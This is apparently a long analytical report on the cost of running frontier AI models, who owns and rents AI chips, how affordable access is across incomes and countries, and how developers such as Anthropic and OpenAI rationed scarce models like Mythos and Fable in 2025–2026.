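| ARC-AGI-1 | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
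| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

The expensive o3 run cost about 900 times the $5 a person received. Within about a year and a half, Opus 4.8 matched it at roughly 1/6,800 of the cost, which was much less than a person received. With k = 900, the formula gives a wait of three years if prices fall tenfold each year and two years if they fall 31-fold, so the actual wait was shorter than either estimate.

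But the starting point exaggerates the fall. OpenAI had spent about 170 times as much to gain the last 12 points, which left a lot of room for savings. Measured from the $26 run, the cost fell about 39-fold while the score rose by 12 points. That is a fall of roughly 12-fold a year, closer to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates.

Customers could not buy the o3 preview's December result at any price and had to wait for another model to get it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, and it scored only 41 percent on its low setting, according to The Decoder.

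By November 2026 the best models were close to full marks on the first two ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the first and 95.8 percent on the second. The expensive runs were now on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In July 2026 a full run of GPT-5.6 at maximum effort cost close to $20,000 and scored under 8 percent, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent for about $18,800, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

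Part of that jump came from software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent, for about $26,100. More reasoning didn't always cost more. On the standard software, Astra with its reasoning turned off scored 35.2 percent and cost about $49,800, nearly twice as much as at maximum effort. This is probably because a model that understands the game needs fewer moves to finish it.

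### AI costs and human wages

The ARC-AGI tests also allow a comparison with wages. ARC Prize paid the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's near-perfect run cost as much as about 1,470 of those attempts. The public part of the test has 25 games, so Astra still cost more per game than a person unless the hidden part it played is nearly 60 times as large.

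On the second version, GPT-5.2 was already cheaper than a person. It cost $1.90 a task, while people were paid $5 a task plus $115 to $150 for showing up. But GPT-5.2 solved only about half the tasks, so the comparison depends on whether the buyer can tell which ones it solved.

Ord made a similar comparison for software work in his 2025 essay on AI agents. He used data from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but about $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 per hour of human work on tasks of an hour and a half, its full time horizon.

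Since o3 failed half of those longest tasks, each success cost about $700 per hour of work, nearly six times the engineer's rate. If prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, a gap of that size closes in nine to thirteen months.

Ord's figures for the OpenAI models are probably too high. METR estimated those models' prices from the price of o1, which was especially expensive. Ord's method also raises the figures, because he takes the large budget a model needs to finish the longest tasks it can manage and divides it by the length of a shorter task. Even if the true costs are several times lower, a model still costs much more per hour on tasks near the limit of its abilities than on easier ones. When a system first reaches human level, much of the work that makes it human-level will be near that limit.

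### Prices are not costs, and tests are not jobs

All of these figures rest on list prices, which a seller can set well above or below what the computing costs. ARC Prize has revised the cost of the 2024 o3 runs twice, because OpenAI never published a price for the preview and ARC Prize had to use another model's price each time. Gundlach and colleagues put the expensive run at about $3,000 per task, while ARC Prize now lists $4,560 for the same computation. The list price is still the right number for an outside buyer, who has to pay it. The developer pays only for the computing, so it can afford uses that would be too expensive for its customers.

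A high price may also last only until a competitor arrives. In July 2026, a month after Fable 5 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). A later article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, gives $1.54 per task for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, which puts Sol's cost at 56% of Fable 5's. By either estimate, customers could buy nearly the same performance for much less. Chips and algorithms don't improve that much in a month, so much of the difference may have come from margins or from how many tokens each model used.

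The larger doubt is whether test scores reflect the ability to do real work. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle, and that below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent, however its developer trains it. A small model might match a large one on science questions and still fail at a month-long project. The price of human-level work would then fall more slowly than the price of a given test score, and the wait would be longer than the formula gives.

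## Who owns the computers and who can afford to use them

A falling price helps a buyer only if a seller has chips free to run the model. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker has sold from the maker's revenue and average prices, then assigns them to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Much of this work relies on judgment. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI thought this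 unlikely and used about 13 percent for 2025 instead.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as Nvidia's H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*. The conversion leaves out memory speed, so it is only a rough guide to how many instances a fleet could run.

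Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar total of 17.1 million.

Epoch AI's ownership data include no separate estimate for governments. The best available substitute is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 large systems. Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in that dataset in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, leaving about a fifth for governments, universities and everyone else. The dataset relies on public information, so it would not include a secret military system.

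### Owners and users

Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them, because a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates the chips that five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval | Main source of chips |
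|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Owns most of them |

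Together they were using about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. Google owns about a quarter of the world's capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets less than half of that. Much of the rest goes to Google's cloud customers and to the systems that choose advertisements and search results. Meta also needs a large part of its capacity to decide what appears in people's feeds.

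If one of these developers had reached human level at the end of 2025, it would have started with roughly a tenth of the world's running capacity or less. If it had OpenAI's chips and each instance needed 1,000 of them, it could have run about 1,700 instances, but only by stopping everything else it ran on those chips. It could then have tried to rent more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been adding capacity faster than the rest of the world. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, two companies start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

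None of these figures identify who uses the computers. When a ministry rents computers from Amazon, the ownership data list them as Amazon's, and when it buys answers from OpenAI, the data include that computing in OpenAI's total. The data therefore show fairly clearly that governments own little AI computing, but they don't show how much governments use.

### The United States, China and everyone else

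Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated these shares from customs records in October 2026.

In an older count of large clusters, from May 2025, the United States also had about three-quarters of the total, but China's share was higher, at 15 percent. Epoch AI noted that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific computing, had only marginal shares. The two counts use different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that the Chinese figures in the cluster data are lower bounds, because they include only systems Epoch AI could verify.

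Smuggling makes China's total AI computing power even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

China is further behind in the size of its largest data centers than in total computing capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 1,112,000, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so Horinger had about 7 percent of its capacity. If a system needed 1,000 H100-equivalents per instance, Horinger could run about 81 instances and Colossus 2 about 1,100.

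Both numbers are estimates based on satellite images, the amount of cooling equipment on site and assumptions about the chips inside. Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 and cost 18 percent as much to build, so each unit of computing at Horinger takes about two and a half times as much electricity and money. If that ratio applied to running a large model, the same work would cost a Chinese operator considerably more. Huawei won't close the gap soon by making more chips, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

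The comparison is a poor guide to what China could do by combining sites. Instances can run in separate buildings, so ten sites like Horinger could do most of the work of one Colossus 2.

### What a country gets by renting

Most countries have far less computing power than China. In 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute divided the world into a "Compute North," the rich countries that host the important AI hardware, and a "Compute South" that has to rent it. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, a preliminary analysis of who can afford AI, summarizes their conclusion that the Compute North has an unfair advantage in setting prices, laws and policies.

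Despite its wealth, Europe is closer to the second group than it might seem. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe's larger AI data centers together will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier.

Renting computing power can give a country nearly everything it needs for everyday work. A hospital in Kenya can send a question to a data center in Virginia and pay the same price per token as a hospital in Virginia. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while owning very little hardware. According to Epoch AI, current US export rules generally allow even Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, with limits on how they use them. Estimates of China's capacity don't include these rented chips.

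But a renter depends on the owner's terms. A cloud company can decide what research it permits, suspend an account or change its prices, and a customer that has built its work around one provider may find it expensive to leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that several competing models may all run on the same company's cloud, so switching models may not reduce the dependence. The owner's government may also restrict exports of both chips and models. Domestic chips give a country some protection against this, but only if it also has the weights of a good enough model to run on them.

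A shortage would hurt small renters first. OpenAI and Anthropic rent too, but they have contracts for years of future supply.

### Contracts for future capacity

An AI developer can reserve chips before anyone has built the data center. It signs a long-term lease, which the data-center company uses to borrow money for construction. Once the site opens, other customers can use that capacity only if the developer gives it up.

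Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that, as of November 2, 2026, it had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of September 30, a total of about $447.5 billion is due before 2031, and nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reported a smaller figure, up to $567 billion for computing, based on the October version of the filing. The totals may not cover the same contracts.

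If Anthropic spent the whole $69.8 billion renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it would have about 4 million of them for a year, equal to a fifth of all the AI capacity sold by the end of 2025. The real number is probably lower, because the money also pays for buildings and power, and Anthropic has said it paid extra for short-term computing.

Anthropic owns almost none of this capacity. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the capacity is on other companies' balance sheets. An ownership table will therefore keep listing those companies as the owners.

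Such contracts leave less computing capacity for everyone else to rent. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

The contracts also put pressure on Anthropic to sell access to its models. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the payments due under them over the following year. Anthropic would need very patient investors to keep an expensive model mostly to itself. If its sales fell short, it might have to give up computing capacity, which other buyers could rent.

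### What people and firms already pay

The Broadband Commission, a United Nations body, considers internet access affordable if it costs no more than 2 percent of a country's average income per person. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies the same limit to ChatGPT. At $20 a month, the Plus subscription is affordable where average income is at least $12,000 a year. The paper concludes that only a handful of wealthy countries meet the limit, which seems too low, since dozens of countries have average incomes above $12,000. At $200 a month, the Pro subscription requires an average income of $120,000, and no country meets the limit. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of Pro costs more than the average annual income.

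By the same rule, only the top fifth of earners in the United States can afford Pro, and the bottom tenth can't afford Plus. The 2 percent limit is arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out free versions and subscriptions that employers pay for. Free versions would be much less likely for a system that cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run.

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, according to Sacra. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of the company's revenue. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230, close to what a $20 monthly subscription costs over a year. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion.

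Spending on AI is much more concentrated than its use. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Anthropic's Claude models available to more than 470,000 employees. Software companies also buy Claude in bulk and build it into products for their customers. A human-level system could also reach many people through a few large buyers, as long as each person needed only a little computing time.

### Who could pay for an instance

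In the table, a customer rents one instance of a human-level system around the clock for a year at $2 per chip-hour, with no markup. The 2 percent limit applies to the customer's whole income or budget.

| Price per year | Price per hour | Chips per instance | Income or budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $11 | 6 | $5 million |
| $1 million | $114 | 57 | $50 million |
| $10 million | $1,142 | 571 | $500 million |

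Almost no household could afford to rent even the cheapest instance for a full year on 2 percent of its income. That would require an income of $5 million, and fewer than one in a thousand American households has that much. But a household with an income of $80,000 could spend 2 percent of it, or $1,600, on renting by the hour. That buys about 140 hours at the lowest price, 14 hours at the middle one and an hour and a half at the highest. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year could spend $20, which buys less than two hours at the lowest price and about one minute at the highest.

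Under the 2 percent limit, a firm that takes in $200,000 per employee needs about 25 employees to afford the $100,000 instance, 250 for the $1 million one and 2,500 for the $10 million one. But this limit matters less to firms than what the work is worth. The $100,000 instance costs $11 an hour, which is less than most office workers in rich countries, so a firm could pay for it out of its wage budget. The $1 million instance costs $114 an hour, about as much as the software engineer in Ord's comparison, who earned $120. At $1,142 an hour, a firm would buy the $10 million instance mainly for work that its staff can't do, or can't do fast enough.

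Universities vary even more. A college with a $50 million budget could rent one instance at the middle price and none at the highest. Harvard, which spends more than $6 billion a year, could rent 12 at the highest price. These numbers are optimistic, because most of a university's budget already goes to salaries and buildings. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to check what companies claim about their best models. At $10 million an instance, researchers at most of the world's universities would be in that position.

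Nearly any national ministry could afford the cheapest instance. The most expensive one would take up 2 percent of a $500 million budget, and few ministries in a poor country have a budget that large. Ministries there would also have to pay a foreign supplier in dollars. The US Department of Defense, with a budget of more than $800 billion, could rent 1,600 of the most expensive instances without spending more than 2 percent of its budget.

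At that price, all the available chips could be rented before buyers ran out of money. The 1.74 million chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run only about 3,000 such instances, even if OpenAI stopped training models and dropped all its other customers. The Department of Defense and five companies that spent as much as Anthropic's five largest customers could afford to rent about 2,700 of them. A firm with 2,500 employees and $10 million to spend might then find nothing left to rent, or a higher price.

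## How AI companies have rationed their most expensive models

When demand for a model exceeds what its developer's chips can serve, the developer has to decide whose requests to run. It can raise the price, limit how much each customer uses, or choose which customers get access. Companies have used all three methods, often on the same model, and each favors different people.

### How each method works and whom it favors

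The most direct way to ration a model is to charge for each token. In November 2026, Anthropic's best model on general sale, Claude Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That was 80 times the price of its small model Haiku 5.5, according to CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking AI bills. In one of CloudZero's examples, Fable reads 800,000 tokens of contracts and writes a 20,000-token analysis for $7.20. Charging by the token favors users who earn the most from each answer. A law firm would hardly notice a $7.20 charge, but the maker of a free app couldn't pay it for every user.

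Most individuals pay a monthly fee instead, and the company limits how much they can use the service in a few hours or a week. Subscribers who rarely use it help pay for those who use their whole allowance. The company can also keep its best model for the more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that the Max and Ultra plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month, let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan have to buy usage credits for it, and people on the free plan can't use it.

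CloudZero estimates that one long job by an AI agent costs $16.10 in Fable tokens. If credits cost the same as tokens bought by developers, one such job a month would nearly double a Pro subscriber's bill. Under the Broadband Commission's limit of 2 percent of average income, the cheapest individual plan that includes Fable is affordable only in the few rich countries where that income is at least $60,000 a year.

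Usage limits mostly stop people who can't pay more, since a Max subscriber who reaches the Fable limit can pay for credits to continue. Limits that apply only at busy hours favor people who can work at night or who live in a different time zone from most customers.

With many models, customers can also choose how much reasoning to pay for. CloudZero lists results for Fable 5.2 on a new version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The costs aren't comparable with those from September. Fable scored 54 at the lowest effort setting, for $3.10 per task, 62 at the default setting for developers, for $9.08, and 65 at the highest, for $26.54. A customer with little money could get most of the score for about an eighth of the maximum cost, much as Ord expected. The highest setting makes sense mainly for people whose problems are hard and valuable to solve.

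Anthropic charges more for faster output. Fable's fast mode costs twice the normal price and produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who can wait up to a day pay half the normal price, so the fastest service costs four times as much as the slowest. The gap was about threefold in Erdil's model of inference costs, so these prices may be fairly close to what the extra chips cost. The pricing benefits people whose time is expensive, such as traders and engineers, but it also lets students who can wait pay less.

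A waiting list is a less predictable way to ration access. In March 2023, OpenAI put developers who wanted to use GPT-4 on a waiting list, and moved some of them up for contributing useful tests of the model. It opened access to its existing paying developers that July. A list like this helps people who hear about a model early or have something the company wants.

The company can also admit only customers it has vetted, so no one else can get access by paying more or waiting. This favors large, well-known organizations, since the company can easily check who they are and may already do business with them.

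### OpenAI's $200 plan and GPT-4.5

Until December 2024, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month, $20 a month bought the best AI available. The new plan removed most usage limits and included o1 pro mode, which used more computation on each question than the ordinary o1 model and wasn't available to $20 subscribers. OpenAI gave free Pro subscriptions to ten medical researchers.

A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on the plan because subscribers used it more than expected. A flat fee with few limits attracts the heaviest users, so even a price ten times as high did not hold demand down. Developers could not use this version of o1 until March 2025, when OpenAI charged them $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. Its successor, o3-pro, cost $20 and $80 for the same amounts when it came out in June.

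GPT-4.5 was expensive because it was very large, not because it reasoned at length before answering. When OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025, developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Subscribers to the $200 plan got it immediately. Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to include the $20 plan but was out of GPUs, the chips that run the model, and would add tens of thousands the next week. Subscribers to the $20 plan began to get access about a week after the launch.

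In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API on July 14, less than five months after releasing it. It recommended GPT-4.1, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and said it was as good or better at many important tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that developers liked GPT-4.5's writing and humor, and promised to bring those qualities to later models. Developers who preferred GPT-4.5 could not keep it by paying more. A company can withdraw an expensive model before it becomes cheap, and the replacement may match it only on the qualities the company measures.

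### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Over eight months in 2026, Anthropic used nearly all of these methods on one class of models. It sells these models to vetted organizations as Mythos. Fable is the same underlying model with safeguards that make it suitable for general sale.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | About 50 invited organizations |
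| June 9 | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Developers and paying subscribers |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Vetted organizations; developers and paying subscribers |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Vetted organizations; developers and paying subscribers |

The first users joined through Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers found them.

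Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at $125 per million. Divided equally among 50 organizations, the full amount would come to $2 million each, so an organization that Anthropic chose didn't necessarily need a large budget. Despite the vetting, a small group of unauthorized users reached the model through an outside vendor's systems on the day of the announcement, Quartz (2026) reported.

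Later in April, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations, and the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). Anthropic did enlarge the program before the June release. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an announcement extending the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

Fable 5, a model of the same class, became available to the public on June 9. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. By June, the restriction applied to particular subjects, whereas in April nearly the whole public had no access to this class of model because a hacker might misuse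 it.

The classifiers also screen for competitors' attempts to distill Fable into their own models. Anthropic says it worries that developers in authoritarian countries would release models with similar abilities and no safeguards. But blocking distillation may also keep prices higher for longer.

Anthropic loosened the safeguards in September. It expected 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In December the Mythos versions were still available only to vetted customers, but security teams and life scientists could by then apply for access.

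### How fast the price fell

The price of this class fell by a factor of 25 / 8 = 3.125 in the 216 days between April 7 and November 9. Over a full year, the same pace would give

3.125^(365 / 216) ≈ 6.9

A roughly sevenfold annual fall is in the middle of the range that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues found for the price of a fixed level of performance. The match is partly luck, because the annual rate depends heavily on the dates used. Nearly all of the fall came in June, when Anthropic cut the price by a factor of 2.5 after only nine weeks. From June to November the price fell by a factor of 1.25, or about 1.7 a year.

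The price comparison is also between different models. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent. The price of work as good as Mythos Preview's has therefore probably fallen further than list prices have.

At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the new version of the Intelligence Index, about twice Fable 5.1's $12.99, even though every token price had fallen by a fifth. The newer model must therefore have used about two and a half times as many tokens per task.

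Some of the fall may also have come from a smaller profit margin, since Anthropic had more competitors by November, or from fuller batches of requests, since it had far more customers. Anthropic has not published its costs, so outsiders can't tell how much either contributed.

The best evidence that the cost of a given level of capability has fallen comes from comparing models on the same tasks. By September 1, Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scored 63 on the Intelligence Index and cost $2.34 per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 had scored 62 and cost $3.14. The Decoder reported that Opus 5, at a lower effort setting, also beat Fable 5 on a test of office work called AA-Briefcase at less than half the cost. So within twelve weeks of Fable 5's release, customers could get similar results for at least a quarter less.

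### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic explained the April restriction as a safety measure. Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, and an attacker with the same model could have found and used them. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

Anthropic had also accidentally published a draft in which it described the model as "very expensive" to serve and wrote that the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release," according to The Information. The company was short of servers at the time, and its services had become less reliable as demand grew.

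Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it lacked chips, and that safety was a convenient explanation. Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) described how this suspicion grew as outside tests suggested that Mythos might be less of an advance than Anthropic had implied. Anthropic maintained that its only motive was safety. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* argued that limited computing capacity was probably at least as important. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that White House officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

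Anthropic answered that "Compute is not a constraint," in a statement published in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (May 1, 2026). The statement was a response to a report about adding more companies to the program, while the draft was about a general release. They could both be true, since Anthropic could easily have had enough chips for 120 organizations but too few for millions of subscribers.

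The choice of partners supports the safety explanation. Anthropic picked organizations that maintain critical software and offered them free credits, whereas a company that only wanted to ration scarce chips could have sold access to the highest bidders. Several of the partners, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, were also Anthropic's investors or suppliers, but they would probably be on any list of companies responsible for critical software, so their selection isn't strong evidence of favoritism.

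The later price lists are stronger evidence that Anthropic restricts some abilities for safety reasons, even when it has the chips to sell the model widely. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, so running costs can't explain why anyone can buy Fable but only vetted organizations can buy Mythos.

But this doesn't show that safety was the only reason in April. Judging by the draft, Anthropic would probably have delayed a general release even if the model had been harmless. It would probably also have delayed a cheap model with the same hacking ability. Since either cost or safety may have been enough to delay the release, it's hard to accept that the motive was purely safety.

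The June release doesn't show how much safety and cost each limited access, because Anthropic introduced the new safeguards and the lower price on the same day. It does show that both obstacles were temporary for most uses. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so nine weeks after the restricted launch the company could sell about the same ability to the public at less than half the price. It is still unknown whether Anthropic could have done so in April, and at what loss.

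### The shortages of spring and summer

Anthropic's shortage of chips affected its older models too. Its annualized sales more than doubled in the first two months of 2026, to $19 billion, and its servers couldn't meet demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic lowered usage limits during peak hours, and that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits.

The shortage was partly a choice. A developer has to order chips long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that buying too many could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and indicated that he would accept losing some customers for a while. Training also uses the machines that serve customers, and according to Axios' source, Anthropic scheduled it around the busiest hours.

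When Fable 5 came out in June, anyone who paid by the token could use it without a special limit. For subscribers, Anthropic planned to include it in their plans at no extra cost until June 22, then charge credits for it until the company had enough capacity to include it in the plans again. One person on a $200 plan complained that Fable was using up 2 percent of the allowance every minute, which would exhaust it in 50 minutes. Gizmodo quoted a user of the social network X who said a "permanent underclass" would begin on June 23.

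That cutoff never took effect as planned. A US export order interrupted access in June, and after the service returned, Anthropic repeatedly postponed the cutoff. From July 20, it made Fable a permanent part of the $100 and $200 plans and of premium seats for business teams. Subscribers with these plans or seats could use up to half of their usage limits on Fable. Subscribers on cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for each use.

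By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored within one point of Fable 5. According to the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit from its paid plans, including the $20 one, and seemed confident that it wouldn't need to restrict the model as Anthropic had. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, he argued that this competition had made Anthropic's original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up chips.

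His explanation is plausible, although new chips may have arrived at the same time. If competition was the reason, Anthropic's earlier limit reflected how it had divided its chips as well as how many it had. Competition can make Anthropic move chips from research to customers, but this pressure would be weaker if every leading developer were short of chips, or if only one company had a human-level system.

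Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which let it set more generous limits. Its looser limits in July are therefore not evidence that its models were cheap to run. When OpenAI was short of chips in February 2025, it made the same $20 subscribers wait behind other customers for GPT-4.5.

Google has also reserved its most computation-heavy service for its highest-paying subscribers. In May 2025, it introduced a plan for about $250 a month. That August, only those subscribers could use Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once. Google limited them to a fixed number of requests a day, even though it owns its chips and data centers. Not all of its newer models have cost more to run. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17 percent less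 per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

### How long each group waited

Large technology, finance and security companies got Mythos Preview first, along with groups that maintain open-source software. Nine weeks later, the public could buy similar abilities in Fable 5. Over those nine weeks, the number of organizations with access to Mythos Preview grew from about 50 to perhaps 200.

Software developers and firms that paid by the token were the next to get access, on June 9. Subscribers also got Fable that day, but only the more expensive plans included lasting access, starting on July 20, 15 weeks after the restricted launch. The $20 subscribers could buy Fable by the token or switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released about three months after Mythos Preview. They could therefore use a model of this quality without waiting for Anthropic to include one in their plan.

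These waits were short partly because the model wasn't extremely expensive. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview about five times as much. Many customers could pay that for at least occasional use. A system that cost thousands of dollars an hour would be far beyond their budgets, and a few more weeks of building data centers wouldn't make it cheap enough to include in a $100 subscription.

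In December, security researchers still needed Anthropic's approval to use the model without its safeguards, however much they could pay. People on the free plan still couldn't use any version of Fable after eight months of waiting. Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview before any of these customers.

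## What company records show about internal and public use

When a developer sells an hour of computing to a customer, it can't use that hour for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in late 2026 that give some idea of how they divide their computing between customers and their own research.

### When a developer keeps a model for itself

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that cost it $2 an hour each, and it can't get any more. Customers will pay $100 for an hour of work by its new human-level system. The developer's researchers have useful work for at most 1,000 instances, and each hour of that work is worth $500 to the company because it brings the next model closer.

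| Chips per instance | Running cost per hour | Instances available | Used for research | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | $20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | $200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The running cost matters because it determines how many hours of work the company can divide between its researchers and its customers. At $2 an hour, the company has far more instances than its researchers need, so it sells nine out of ten. At $20 an hour it sells none, although customers would pay $100, five times the running cost. An hour of work takes the same number of chips whoever uses it, so the company only has to compare that $100 with the $500 the hour is worth to the company itself.

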